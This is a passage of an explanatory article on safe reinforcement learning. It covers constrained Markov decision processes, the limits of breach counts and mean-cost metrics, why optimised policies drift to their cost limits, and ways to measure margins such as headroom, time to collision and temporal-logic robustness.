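# Measuring whether a learned policy respects its constraints

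## Constraints, costs and what a violation count leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and error. At each step the software observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and range sensor readings), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, which its designers set up to be high when the task goes well. The next state depends on the action and partly on chance, and the cycle repeats. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and an episode is one complete trial of a policy from start to finish. Training gradually changes the policy to raise the average total reward per episode.

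Safe reinforcement learning adds conditions that the policy must meet while it earns its reward, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from people. Each condition is called a constraint, and each time the policy breaks one is a breach (many papers write "violation"). To check a finished policy, researchers usually run it for some number of episodes and count or add up the breaches. The count is easy to compute and compare, but it leaves out nearly everything else that happened in those episodes, including how close the policy came to a breach when none occurred.

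### Reward, cost and the cost limit

A designer could simply subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something dangerous. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that nobody can tell beforehand which size of penalty buys the safety they want: with a small one the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and with a severe one it may learn nothing at all. They proposed that the field keep two separate accounts and standardise on the constrained Markov decision process, a framework from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance.) Besides the reward $r_t$, the environment issues at each step $t$ a cost $c_t$, which is zero while the constraint holds and positive when the policy breaks it. The training problem is then

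$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all randomness. The cost limit $d$ is the largest expected total cost per episode that the problem allows. The slack, $d-J_C(\pi)$, is the unused part of this limit. It describes the policy's average behaviour, not its behaviour in any single episode.

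The limit is often well above zero. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of simulated robot tasks in this form. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran several of them in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy can average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still comply.

### Limits on the total, on the chance and on every step

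Expected total cost is only one of the things that a designer might want to bound. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven formulations. One of them, the joint chance constraint, bounds the probability that an episode contains any breach:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\delta ,$$

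where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ the set of unsafe states. One unsafe step and five hundred count alike here. A step-wise constraint is stricter and requires

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(c_t\le\xi\big)=1\quad\text{for every } t ,$$

with $\xi$ a threshold on the cost of a single step. If $\xi$ is zero, the policy may never break the constraint. This is a hard constraint: it must hold at every step, and good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for a breach. (A designer can also bound the expected cost of each step. That still takes an average over episodes, so some of them may contain a breach.)

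A simple inequality connects the chance of a breach with the expected total. An episode with a breach has at least one unsafe step, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{any breach})\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{number of unsafe steps}] .$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, then by Markov's inequality the probability that an episode contains a breach is also at most 0.01. With a limit of 25, the inequality gives an upper bound of 25 on that probability, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1.

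*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the inequality to choose costs. Over an episode of $T+1$ states, it assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The total equals the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so a policy that meets the requirement breaches in at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes. (The guarantee is slightly looser if the training problem gives later steps less weight.) A policy can stay within that fraction and still fail the requirement. For example, a policy that breaches in one episode out of a thousand, but stays in the hazard for all 1,000 steps of that episode, has a breach probability of 0.1 per cent. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, so it fails any such test with $\delta$ below 1.

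Hard constraints also require a policy to avoid some states that are not themselves unsafe. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, admit only policies that have zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They point out that in some states that look harmless, no available action is certain to keep the system out of danger. For example, a car that has not hit anything may already be going too fast to stop in time.

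### How one episode pays for another

Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. If the cost limit is 25, the policy complies with a slack of 15 because its mean cost is 10, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. The zero-cost episodes offset the high-cost ones in the mean.

Training does not necessarily discourage this pattern. Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, maximise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$ and raise the weight $\lambda$ while the mean cost exceeds the limit $d$. The update uses only the mean cost, so the method treats this policy the same as one that incurs a cost of 10 every time.

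The obvious repair is to count only the excess over the limit. If the limit $d$ is 25, two episodes that cost 0 and 50 deviate from it by $-25$ and $+25$, which cancel. Replacing each deviation with $\max(0,\,C-d)$, where $C$ is the episode's cost, gives a total of 25, which no later episode can reduce. Theorists who study learning algorithms do something similar. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) sum only the positive deviations and give automated anaesthesia as a case where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a total with cancellation can stay at zero while the total without it grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Both papers, though, compare the *expected* performance of successive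 policies during learning, so they still average across the episodes of any single policy. Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantees do not make each episode safe.

Offsetting can also happen within an episode. If the constraint compares the summed cost with a threshold, many low-cost steps can offset one very high-cost step. Xiong and colleagues therefore take the positive part at each step. The same problem occurs in language models, where the "episode" is a single answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) compares a method that constrains the average harmfulness score with Rectified Policy Optimization, which penalises only the positive part of each answer's score. At the end of training, Rectified Policy Optimization left a few unsafe answers per batch, while about a third of answers were still unsafe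 with the constraint on the average.

When costs cannot be negative and the limit $d$ is zero, no episode can offset a breach in another, so the expected total stays within the limit only if breaches have probability zero. This makes the averaged constraint a hard one, but in practice training tends to miss it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the target cost to zero for every constrained algorithm they compared in *GUARD*, a benchmark of simulated robots, and found that the standard ones still had difficulty reaching zero violations.

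### The usual reports

An evaluator can summarise $N$ episodes in several ways. Let episode $i$ have $T_i$ steps and total cost $C_i$, and let $b_{i,t}$ be 1 if the policy breaches the constraint at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Let $m_{i,t}$ be the margin, the signed distance from the constraint at step $t$, which is positive when the constraint holds. The table applies the common measures to two policies, each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step. The erratic policy is the one from Tetteh and Fleming's example. The steady policy has a cost of 10 in every episode.

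| Measure | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 10 | 10 |
| Share of steps in breach | $\sum_{i,t} b_{i,t}\,/\,\sum_i T_i$ | 1% | 1% |
| Share of episodes with a breach | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_t b_{i,t}$ | 100% | 10% |
| Largest violation | $\max_{i,t}\,\max(0,-m_{i,t})$ | costs do not determine it | costs do not determine it |
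| Mean of the worst 10% of episode costs | $\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$ | 10 | 100 |

In the last row $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(100)}$ are the episode costs in ascending order. The quantity it estimates is the conditional value-at-risk, which for a worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes stays at or below.

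The erratic policy looks ten times better than the steady one by share of episodes with a breach, but ten times worse by the worst tenth, so the comparison depends on which row a paper prints. Some papers also use "violation rate" for the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit, so an episode with a few unsafe steps may not count. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rate next to the mean excess over the limit. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, one method had a violation rate of 0.184 and the other 0.356, yet the mean excess was about 2.2 for both, because the first method's violating episodes exceeded the limit by about 12 and the second's by about 6.

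Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost across all episodes. The clearest example of the pattern in their title is CPO, which had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. CPO also performed very poorly at its task, with a return of 2.9, while three other algorithms reached about 25.

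To measure the largest violation, an evaluator needs the margin, which the usual cost signal does not contain. This is partly a design choice. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) mentions driving studies that base the cost on the car's distance from the edge of the road, but uses a cost of 1 or 0 because that is simpler and carries over to other tasks. Some environments grade the cost by how deep the robot goes into a hazard, but they still assign a cost of zero whether the robot passes one centimetre or one metre outside it.

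### What benchmarks have reported since 2019

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated arenas in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. They proposed three measures: the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate therefore includes every unsafe thing the robot did while learning. They argued that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events and that the rate allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They also acknowledged that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

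Their rule for ranking agents puts any agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. It ranks the rest by return and cost rate, so it makes no difference how far below the limit the final policy's cost lies. They justified this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

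Later benchmarks have mostly kept the mean. Zhao and colleagues report reward, cost and cost rate relative to an algorithm that ignores the constraint. On the DSRL benchmark, which is for policies that learn from recorded data, a policy usually counts as safe if its episode cost, averaged over the evaluation episodes, is at most the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows this rule with 20 episodes for each of three training runs, and warns that it does not test the constraint state by state. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, average over 128 episodes and call a policy safe when its cost is below 25. They list using only expected cumulative cost among their limitations. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), however, adds a measure of how many unsafe steps come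 in a row, and points out that an agent can lower its total cost by learning to end the episode early.

### Two policies without a breach

The policies and numbers in this example are invented. A robot moves about a room and must keep a set distance from a wall. Its margin is its actual distance from the wall minus the required distance. For policy A, the smallest margin in each episode follows a normal distribution with mean 0.40 m and standard deviation 0.08 m. For policy B, the mean is 0.08 m and the standard deviation is 0.02 m. An evaluator runs each policy for 1,000 simulated episodes, with exact readings, and records no breach by either.

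Every measure in the table above is then zero for both policies, including the tail average and the largest violation. This is unsurprising, because both policies rarely breach the limit. A breaches only when its smallest margin is at least five standard deviations below the mean, which happens in about 3 episodes out of 10 million. B breaches at four standard deviations below its mean, or in about 3 episodes out of 100,000, so a run of 1,000 episodes will have no breaches about 97 times in 100. B is still roughly a hundred times as likely as A to breach in any given episode. In 95 per cent of episodes, B's closest approach is between 4 and 12 cm from the limit, against 24 to 56 cm for A. But these figures come from how the example was constructed, and an evaluator who kept only the breach counts would have none of them.

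A and B tie for safety on those counts, so the policy with the higher return ranks first. That may well be B, since the short way round a room often runs along the wall and training tends to use up whatever margin the constraint leaves. Under the saturation argument, the tie is fair because neither robot went too near the wall. Whether that is good enough depends on things the evaluator did not record, such as how much margin each policy keeps in its typical and worst episodes, and how often and for how long B comes within a few centimetres of the limit. It also depends on what happens when the robot's range sensor or the evaluator's own instrument reads slightly long, and on how small a breach probability can be claimed after 1,000 clean episodes.

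## Why an optimised policy ends up close to its limit

A policy can usually get more reward by using the slack in its constraint. If a robot is allowed an expected cost of 25 per episode and incurs only 15, a quicker or bolder policy that uses the remaining 10 will often get a higher reward, and an algorithm that searches for the highest reward tends to move towards it. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in idealised problems the best policy's expected cost equals the limit.

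### The best policy has no slack

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and training may choose any stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose also that at least one policy keeps its expected cost within the limit $d$, but that every policy with the highest reward attainable without the constraint has an expected cost above $d$. Then every policy $\pi^*$ with the highest reward among those that comply has an expected cost $J_C(\pi^*)$ of exactly $d$.

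The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $\pi^*$ had slack, so that $J_C(\pi^*)<d$, and let $\pi_r$ be a policy with the highest reward overall. By assumption $\pi_r$ costs more than $d$. It also earns strictly more than $\pi^*$, because otherwise $\pi^*$ would be a compliant policy with the highest reward overall, and we assumed that there is none. Now toss a weighted coin before each episode, and run $\pi_r$ with probability $p$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The expected reward of this mixture is $(1-p)J_R(\pi^*)+pJ_R(\pi_r)$, which exceeds $J_R(\pi^*)$ for every $p>0$. Its expected cost is $(1-p)J_C(\pi^*)+pJ_C(\pi_r)$, which stays within $d$ as long as

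$$p\le\frac{d-J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi_r)-J_C(\pi^*)} .$$

The right-hand side is positive because $\pi^*$ has slack. A small enough $p$ therefore gives a compliant mixture that earns more than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$.

The mixture is not a stationary policy, because its actions depend on an earlier coin toss, but a stationary policy can match its expected reward and cost. These depend only on how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight, as in the theorem. A stationary policy can reproduce the mixture's frequencies by choosing each action in a state in the same proportion as the mixture does there. Fan and colleagues work directly with these frequencies, called occupancy measures.

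Suppose a robot has a safe policy with reward 10 and cost 0, and a fast policy with reward 20 and cost 50. The limit on expected cost is 25. A mixture that runs the fast policy with probability $p$ has expected reward $10+10p$ and expected cost $50p$, so the largest permitted $p$ is one half. This gives an expected reward of 15 and an expected cost of 25, which is exactly at the limit, although half of the episodes have a cost of twice the limit.

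Reward rises by 10 here as expected cost rises by 50, so each unit of slack below the limit lowers reward by 0.2. A policy with a mean cost of 20 gets a reward of 14, instead of the 15 it would get at the limit.

The costs need not be so uneven across episodes. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) uses a known property of problems with one constraint: an optimal policy is in general deterministic except in a single state, where it randomises between two actions. This property fixes the mean cost, but the spread across episodes depends on how often the robot visits that state. If it passes through once per episode, some episodes take the higher-cost action and the rest cost much less. If it returns hundreds of times in an episode, the choices largely average out and most episodes cost about the same.

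This reasoning also applies only when the constraint binds. If the fast policy had a cost of 20, it would already comply, and the robot would run it in every episode and stay 5 below the limit.

### Neural networks and the unused part of the limit

Most policies in safe reinforcement learning are neural networks, and the proof does not automatically apply to them because it requires that training be able to choose the mixture. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the mixture. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds if some setting of the network's weights achieves exactly as much reward as the best compliant policy of any kind. Even then, the result applies only to the global optimum, and training moves in small steps that can stop at a local optimum where the policy is still below its limit.

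They therefore add a local result. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, that is, the directions in which a small change to the network's weights raises each of them fastest. If $g_r\cdot g_c>0$ and the slack is small enough, a step along $g_c$ that uses up a fraction $\beta$ of the slack raises the expected reward by approximately

$$\beta\,\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)\,\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2} .$$

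The last factor is how much the objective improves, locally, per unit of slack used. In the example with two policies, the only adjustable number is $p$, the gradients are 10 and 50, and the factor is $500/2500=0.2$, as before. If the two gradients are at right angles or point in opposing directions, using up slack in this way gains nothing to first order.

In practice trained networks finish on both sides of the limit. Most of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested ended above it, while Fan and colleagues write that standard gradient methods often settle inside. Their own algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), treats any distance from the limit as an error to correct. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, each update changes the weights in the direction

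$$g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c-\eta\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert} .$$

The part without $\eta$ raises reward while leaving cost unchanged to first order. The part with $\eta$, a positive constant, lowers the cost of a policy that is over the limit $d$ and raises the cost of one that is under it. The expected cost converges to $d$ from either side if the gradients are exact, the step sizes shrink suitably and the cost gradient never vanishes. The proof does not cover the working version, which estimates all these quantities from samples.

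Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium. They compared it with CRPO, which improves reward when the policy meets the constraint and reduces cost when it doesn't, and with ESPO, which combines the reward and cost gradients according to how they interact. BSPG reached the highest episode reward and kept its mean cost near the limit, while the other two methods settled at costs well below it. Fan and colleagues caution that these training curves, which cover only this task, do not establish a ranking in other environments.

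Their main diagnostic is the absolute difference between measured cost and the limit $d$, where smaller is better. With a limit of 25, mean costs of 23 and 27 therefore get the same score, though only the first complies. The convergence result also doesn't require the constraint to bind. If the highest reward were available at a cost of 5, the exact update would still push the cost up to 25 under the same assumptions, and the policy would take on risk without gaining any reward. A mean cost that close to the limit is also hard to tell from one slightly above it without a great many episodes.

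### Expected cost and physical distance

A policy's expected cost can equal $d$ even if the robot rarely drives near the edge of a hazard. In the mixture example, the safe policy might pass two metres from the hazard and the fast one might go straight through the middle. The robot would then spend almost no time just outside the hazard, though the mixture's expected cost is exactly $d$.

When the limit is zero, every compliant policy has an expected cost of exactly zero, because costs are never negative. The theorem's conclusion is therefore trivially true for all of them. Apart from their very small breach probabilities, policies A and B are both at the cost limit, although A typically stays 40 cm from the physical limit and B only 8 cm.

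Physical closeness needs its own argument, which depends on where the rewards are. Suppose a robot has to drive from one side of a pillar to the other without coming within 1 m of the pillar's centre. The start and the goal are each 2 m from the centre, on opposite sides. If the robot keeps an additional margin $m$, its shortest route is a straight line to the circle of radius $R=1+m$, an arc around it, and a straight line to the goal, with a total length of

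$$L=2\sqrt{4-R^2}+R\,\big(\pi-2\arccos(R/2)\big) .$$

The route is 4.51 m long with no margin, 4.60 m with a margin of 8 cm and 5.03 m with 40 cm. A robot with policy A's typical margin (40 cm) would drive about 9 per cent further than one with policy B's (8 cm). Close to the limit, each centimetre of margin adds about a centimetre to the route. The cost signal does not depend on the margin, so if reward falls as the route gets longer, the best margin is zero. If the goals were all on one side of the pillar, the same algorithm might produce a policy that never goes near it.

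This calculation assumes that the robot goes exactly where the policy sends it, and noise changes the result. In a standard textbook example, a software agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge, and the shortest path runs right beside the drop. As Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) note in *Viability of Future Actions*, the classic algorithms Q-learning and SARSA learn different paths here, even though both try random moves during training. Q-learning evaluates each action as if the best actions will follow, so it learns the path along the edge. SARSA evaluates the actions the agent takes, including the random ones, and it learns a safer path because a random move beside the cliff may end in a fall. A policy learns to keep its distance when training penalises the accidents that closeness causes. If training includes no such accidents, the policy does not learn to leave a margin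 for them later, for example when a range sensor reads slightly long.

### Braking at the last moment

An optimiser that has to estimate the limit faces a further problem, even if its estimate is very good. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a wall at distance $D$. In each episode the controller chooses the entry speed $v$, which is also the reward, and then brakes as hard as possible. The car decelerates at a rate $\theta$ that the controller does not know, and stops after a distance of $v^2/(2\theta)$. The highest safe entry speed is therefore $\sqrt{2D\theta}$.

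After each stop the controller gets a reading of $\theta$ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ stops it averages the readings into an estimate $\hat\theta$, treats the estimate as the truth, and enters at $\sqrt{2D\hat\theta}$. The distance that the car now needs to stop is

$$\frac{2D\hat\theta}{2\theta}=D\,\frac{\hat\theta}{\theta} ,$$

so it hits the wall whenever $\hat\theta>\theta$. The average of the readings is as likely to be too high as too low, which makes the probability of a collision exactly one half. It is one half after ten stops and one half after ten million. More data make the overshoot smaller without making it any rarer.

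The remedy is to subtract a margin from the estimate before choosing the speed. For a collision probability of at most $\delta$ in the next episode, the margin has to be at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $1-\delta$. It is about 2.33 for a risk of 1 per cent. The table uses values from one of Saligrama's simulations, $D=1$, $\theta=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, and takes the units to be metres and seconds. The last column assumes that the average reading happens to equal the true value.

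| Earlier stops | Collision probability without a margin | Average overshoot in a collision | Speed given up to reduce the risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 8 cm | 12% |
| 100 | 50% | 2.4 cm | 3.6% |
| 900 | 50% | 0.8 cm | 1.2% |

This margin protects a single episode, so for a run of $T$ episodes Saligrama's controller uses a wider margin that holds simultaneously at all times. It keeps the probability of any collision during the run at or below $1/T^2$. Its total loss of reward compared with a controller that knows $\theta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

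The car can do this because every stop provides a new reading and uses nothing up. Saligrama also describes a device that uses up a fixed thermal reserve as it runs. A command of size $u$ earns a reward of $u$ but consumes $\theta u^2$ of the reserve, and the controller can learn about $\theta$ only by issuing commands. Suppose there are 1,000 commands of size at most 1, the reserve is 2, and the sensor noise has standard deviation 1. A healthy device, with $\theta=0$, permits a total reward of 1,000. If the device might instead be worn, with $\theta=1$, a controller that stays within the worn device's reserve can earn at most about 45. The readings it can collect within that reserve are too weak to show reliably which device it has. By Saligrama's lower bound, any controller that keeps the breach probability at or below one in a million, whether the device is healthy or worn, gives up at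 least about 175 of the 1,000 on a healthy device. A longer run would not help, because the reserve limits the total evidence the controller can collect.

### What it costs to keep a distance

A designer can ask for slack directly by training the policy against a stricter limit, $d-\epsilon$. The price follows from the mixing argument in reverse. Suppose that some policy $\pi^0$ has a slack of $\Xi$ under the original limit. Running $\pi^0$ with probability $\epsilon/\Xi$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise gives a mixture that meets the stricter limit, so the best policy under that limit earns at most

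$$\frac{\epsilon}{\Xi}\,\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi^0)\big)$$

less than $\pi^*$. In the example with two policies, the safe policy has a slack of 25 and earns 5 less than the best mixture. A margin of $\epsilon=5$ therefore costs at most $5/25\times5=1$ of reward, which agrees with the fall from 15 to 14. The margin is expensive when even the safest policy has little slack.

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, uses a margin of this kind that shrinks during training. The margin starts large, while the algorithm still knows little about its surroundings, then falls roughly as $t^{-1/6}$ with the number of episodes $t$, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. In return, the total excess over the limit stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, even when episodes under the limit aren't allowed to offset those over it. The total shortfall in reward over $T$ episodes can grow as $T^{5/6}$.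 The best competing guarantees hold that growth to $\sqrt T$ but let the excess grow as $\sqrt T$ too. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the reward shortfall could reach 100,000 under FlexDOME's guarantee, compared with 1,000 under the competing ones.

FlexDOME also adds terms that damp oscillation to its training objective. The two-policy example shows why a Lagrangian method may need them. When the weight on cost is exactly 0.2, the safe and fast policies both score 15. At a slightly lower weight the fast policy scores higher, and at a slightly higher weight the safe policy does, so training can swing between costs of 50 and 0 without settling on the mixture. When Zuo and colleagues removed the damping terms, severe oscillations came back.

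The FlexDOME experiments used small random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. FlexDOME kept the excess near zero in each episode, but earned slightly less reward than the strongest competitor when the limit was fixed. The experiments used the theoretical margin multiplied by $10^{-5}$, because the theoretical value was too conservative. The results are therefore encouraging for shrinking margins in general, but weak evidence for the size the proof prescribes.

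A stricter limit on expected cost still doesn't guarantee any particular distance from the hazard, and a limit of zero can't be lowered. The designer can instead enlarge the hazard region, for instance by starting the cost 10 cm further out. In the pillar example, this lengthens the shortest route by 11 cm, or about 2.5 per cent. The optimised policy then runs along the new edge, 10 cm from the old one.

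Massiani and colleagues obtain distance from the limit less directly, through entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The method adds it to the reward at every step, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ called the temperature. A policy that chooses evenly among $k$ actions has an entropy of $\ln k$. In the cliff grid, all four moves are safe in the open, so a safe policy can have an entropy of up to $\ln 4\approx1.39$ per step. Beside the cliff only three moves are safe, so the maximum is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. States next to a hazard therefore yield less reward, and so do the states that lead to them. As Massiani and colleagues raised the temperature, the most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal.

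They then trained policies without noise on two simulated machines, and tested each policy's most likely action with random disturbances added. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards 40°, an angle at which its motor is too weak to stop it falling, and penalised it for passing 90°. At higher temperatures the policy held the pendulum closer to upright, further from the rewarded angle, and withstood considerably larger disturbances. The other machine, a one-legged hopper, also became more robust, but its gait slowed, and some high-temperature policies stood still and collected the reward for not falling over.

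When the constraint is enforced with a penalty, as in these two tests, a high enough temperature makes the policy *less* safe unless the penalty grows with it, because entropy and penalty compete. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the most likely action safe, but their evidence that the policy also withstands disturbances is experimental. The entropy bonus depends on how many actions remain safe, which is only loosely connected with distance. A robot that can steer precisely may have nearly all its actions available a centimetre from a wall, so the bonus would give it little push away. No temperature setting corresponds to a margin of, say, 20 cm, so the designer has to train the policy and measure how far away it stays.

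## How to measure the distance to a constraint

To measure how far a policy stays from a limit, an evaluator has to turn a yes-or-no constraint into a margin $m(s)$ that is positive exactly where the constraint holds in state $s$. Many functions meet this condition, so the size of the margin depends on which one the evaluator picks.

For example, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) simulates a car that must keep out of a disc with a radius of 0.5 m. Its function is $\tanh\big((r^2-0.25)/10\big)$, where $r$ is the car's distance in metres from the disc's centre. This suits the paper's mathematics, which needs a bounded function with the right sign, but it measures distance poorly. The value is 0.011 at 10 cm outside the disc and 0.197 at 1 m, so it grows 18 times while the distance grows 10 times. Between 4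 m and 5 m outside it, the value rises only from 0.96 to 0.995.

### Distance and headroom

The simplest margin is the difference between the constrained quantity and its limit. If a distance $d(s)$ must be at least $d_{\min}$, the margin is $m=d(s)-d_{\min}$. For an upper limit on a speed, force or temperature $q$, it is $m=q_{\max}-q(s)$. The evaluator needs the quantity, the limit and, for solid objects, their shapes. For example, if a round robot with a radius of 0.15 m must stay at least 0.30 m from a wall, and its centre is 0.62 m from the wall, its margin is $0.62-0.15-0.30=0.17$ m.

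Approximating vehicles with crude shapes can make even this calculation wrong. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a risk score for driving. One input is the clearance between two vehicles, calculated as the distance between their centres minus half the diagonal of each vehicle's bounding box. For two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the half-diagonals add up to 4.85 m (ignoring height). When one car overtakes the other with their centres 3.5 m apart, the clearance is $-1.35$ m, although the cars' sides are 1.7 m apart. A trained model can learn to allow for this, but an evaluator who used the clearance as a margin would record a breach every time one car overtook another normally.

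Headroom works well for quantities that the policy can hold steady or reverse almost at once, such as a gripper's force or a light robot's speed. It fails when the system has momentum, because it doesn't measure where the system is heading.

### Time to collision

Time to collision divides the gap $g$ by the closing speed $v$:

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{g}{v}\quad\text{for } v>0 .$$

A car 20 m behind a lorry and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the gap is constant or growing, dividing it by the closing speed gives no meaningful value, and evaluators usually set the time to collision to infinity. A car driving 2 m behind another, both at exactly 30 m/s, therefore has an infinite time to collision, although it will hit the car in front almost as soon as that car brakes. *AgentDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenarios by Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), records the smallest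 time to collision and also the smallest headway (the distance to the vehicle in front), which makes such cases visible.

Four seconds may be plenty or too little, so the evaluator also has to subtract a required time. Luo and colleagues use

$$m=\mathrm{TTC}-\Big(t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v}{a}+\epsilon\Big) ,$$

where $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time, $a$ the available deceleration and $\epsilon$ an allowance for uncertainty. (They also keep the bracket between a fixed minimum and maximum.) With a reaction time of 1 second, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.2 seconds, the car behind the lorry needs 2.2 seconds and has a margin of 1.8. The requirement is cautious. At its present speed, the car would cover its braking distance of $v^2/(2a)$ in $v/(2a)$ seconds, so the formula counts braking twice over. A slightly negative margin does not yet mean that the car must crash.

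The evaluator must also choose whether to extrapolate the future or read it from the recorded trajectories. Extrapolating from present speeds gives a warning whenever two vehicles are on course to collide, even if one of them then swerves. Luo and colleagues use the recorded trajectories to calculate the training target for their score, so the time to collision is finite only if the vehicles collide, and every near miss has an infinite margin. They therefore train part of the model on a separate label, which marks the first moment a vehicle collides or brakes or swerves unusually hard. If a policy has no recorded breaches, only the extrapolated version can show differences between episodes.

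### Rules that cover a whole episode

Some constraints concern the order or timing of events. For example, a robot must always keep clear of a wall and eventually reach its goal. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes two ways to evaluate a rule on a recorded signal. One returns true or false, and the other returns a number called the robustness. For a simple condition $f(s_t)\ge c$, the robustness is $f(s_t)-c$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

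Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.30 m from the wall and eventually come within 0.20 m of its goal. If $d_t$ is its distance from the wall and $g_t$ its distance from the goal, the robustness is

$$\rho=\min\Big\{\min_t\,(d_t-0.30),\ \max_t\,(0.20-g_t)\Big\} .$$

| Step | Distance from wall | Wall margin | Distance from goal | Goal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 m | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | −1.80 m |
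| 1 | 0.55 m | 0.25 m | 1.40 m | −1.20 m |
| 2 | 0.38 m | 0.08 m | 0.80 m | −0.60 m |
| 3 | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | −0.10 m |
| 4 | 0.85 m | 0.55 m | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |

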